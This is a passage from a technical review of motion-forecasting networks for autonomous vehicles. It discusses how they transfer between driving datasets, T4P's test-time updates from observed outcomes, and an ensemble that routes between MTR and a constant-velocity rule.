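**Unsuitable training settings.** All the networks kept training settings that their developers had tuned for Argoverse 2. Both versions of EP still came close to QCNet on Waymo's own scenarios, so the settings were at least adequate for learning Waymo. It is unclear whether other settings would transfer better.

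Trimming QCNet's inputs to fit in memory seems to explain little of its transfer loss. When Yao retrained the model with the nearest 150 map elements instead of 80, the loss fell only from 0.295 to 0.278 m. Both runs also limited scenes to 50 road users, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of that limit.

Reducing the size of one dataset isolates the effect of size better than comparing two different datasets. When Feng and colleagues cut down Waymo's data, AutoBot's transfer loss became much larger. This shows that more data from the same source can improve transfer, even if a large dataset doesn't always transfer better than a small one from elsewhere.

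Pretraining is another way to get more from the same recordings. FMAE can learn to fill in hidden parts of a scene before it learns to forecast. On Argoverse 2's official test, its minADE was 0.709 m with this pretraining and 0.727 m in Yao's table, which appears to describe the version without it. The tests across datasets used FMAE without pretraining, so the 0.018 m gain was measured only on familiar data.

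### Learning from outcomes on the road

A predictor could instead keep learning after deployment, since every forecast soon meets its outcome. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *T4P*, built a system that does this:

1. Before deployment, a network based on FMAE learns two tasks on the original dataset. It forecasts six paths for each road user, and it reconstructs tracks and pieces of lane that the training procedure has hidden.
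2. On the road, the system stores what it observes. Once a full forecast period has passed, it has both the input for an earlier moment and the future that followed.
3. It updates all layers of the network to reduce the errors on both tasks for that earlier moment.
4. It also keeps a list of 128 numbers, called a token, for each road user. The token starts from an average for cars, pedestrians or another class, and the updates adjust it for as long as that road user stays in view.
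5. The updated network and tokens produce the next forecast.

The table gives minADE over six modes, in metres.

| Trained on → used on | Forecast length | No updates | T4P | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.391 | 0.391 | 72% |
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.047 | 0.537 | 49% |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.431 | 0.336 | 22% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.122 | 0.776 | 31% |
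| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.153 | 0.996 | 14% |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.621 | 0.549 | 12% |

The gains were largest for networks trained on INTERACTION, which covers only a few sites, and smallest for those trained on Waymo's varied data. This is consistent with the idea that updates make up for limited coverage in the training data.

This method learns from outcomes, so unlike lane coordinates or polynomials, it can also correct a conditional shift, such as drivers yielding less often. DUA, a method that only adjusts the network to the statistics of the new inputs, gave higher errors in all six cases than making no updates.

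Part of T4P's gain is unrelated to distribution shift. The network sees only one or two seconds of history, but a token can carry information about a driver from much earlier in the scene, which would help in a familiar city too. In the move from INTERACTION to Lyft, the error was 0.581 m without individual tokens and 0.391 m with the full system. Testing T4P on the dataset it was trained on would show how much of the gain remains without shift.

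The reconstruction task helps mainly when the network is updated during use, when it seems to protect what the network has already learned. Adding the task only to the original training raised the average error for three-second forecasts from 0.956 to 1.047 m and lowered it for six-second forecasts from 0.965 to 0.946 m. In the move from nuScenes to Lyft, Park and colleagues found that updating every layer using forecast errors alone gave an error of 0.942 m, worse than the 0.864 m from updating only the output layers. Updating every layer with both tasks gave the lowest error, 0.776 m.

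A network can compare a forecast with what actually happened only after the forecast period of three or six seconds has passed. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car reaches the crossing point after 3.75 seconds, so a network that forecasts six seconds ahead couldn't learn from that car in time and could only apply what it had learned from earlier drivers. Shortening the wait can also make forecasts less accurate. For an older method that updates only the last layer, halving the wait raised the average error of three-second forecasts from 0.691 to 0.913 m.

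The system can also learn from tracking errors. If a tracker swaps two pedestrians' identities, the network learns to expect turns that nobody made. Park and colleagues tested T4P on dataset tracks instead of output from a live tracker, so their results don't measure this risk.

Training on correct tracks can still produce wrong predictions when the robot influences what it observes. If a cautious car always waits at left turns, oncoming drivers have no reason to yield. The network then learns that they never yield, and the car becomes even more cautious.

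### Falling back on a simple rule

*Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the learned predictor, MTR, unchanged and adds the constant-velocity rule as an alternative. Both forecast each scene, and a second network, the router, scores the two forecasts and passes on the one with the higher score.

The router trains alongside MTR. After each training forecast, the procedure checks whether MTR or the rule came closer to the recorded path, then adjusts the router to score the better one higher. The loss is −ln σ(better score − worse score). The paper calls σ a ReLU, but that would leave the loss undefined whenever the router ranks the forecasts wrongly, so the example here uses the logistic function, which is usual for such losses. The loss is 0.20 if the better forecast scores 2 and the worse one 0.5, and 1.70 if the scores are reversed.

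Training the router and MTR together gives the router examples of bad learned forecasts, because MTR is often worse than the rule early in training. A fully trained MTR beats the rule in most familiar scenes, so a router trained only on its forecasts might learn to pick MTR every time.

Li and colleagues report that the combination beat both of its parts when they trained it on either Waymo's data or Argoverse and tested it on the other, especially for longer forecasts. They also found many scenes in which the rule alone was more accurate than MTR. If a straight line at constant speed is a good forecast, the scene wasn't hard to predict, so a large error by MTR there is probably transfer loss. Some such cases will also occur on familiar data, so the useful figure is how much more common they become when the dataset changes.

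How much a router helps depends on how often it selects the more accurate predictor. Suppose that in half of all scenes MTR's error is 1 m and the rule's is 5 m, and in the other half MTR's is 6 m and the rule's is 3 m. MTR alone averages an error of 3.5 m, and a perfect router averages 2 m. A router that is equally reliable in both kinds of scene has to choose correctly more than 57% of the time to beat MTR alone.

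The router learns from the same dataset as MTR, so it may misjudge the same unfamiliar scenes. Li and colleagues argue that comparing two forecasts is easier than making one. But the bad forecasts the router learned from came from an unfinished network on familiar roads, and they may look quite different from a finished network's confident mistakes at a foreign roundabout. The rule can also only forecast a straight line, so it will miss an oncoming car's turn across the robot's path however reliable the router is.
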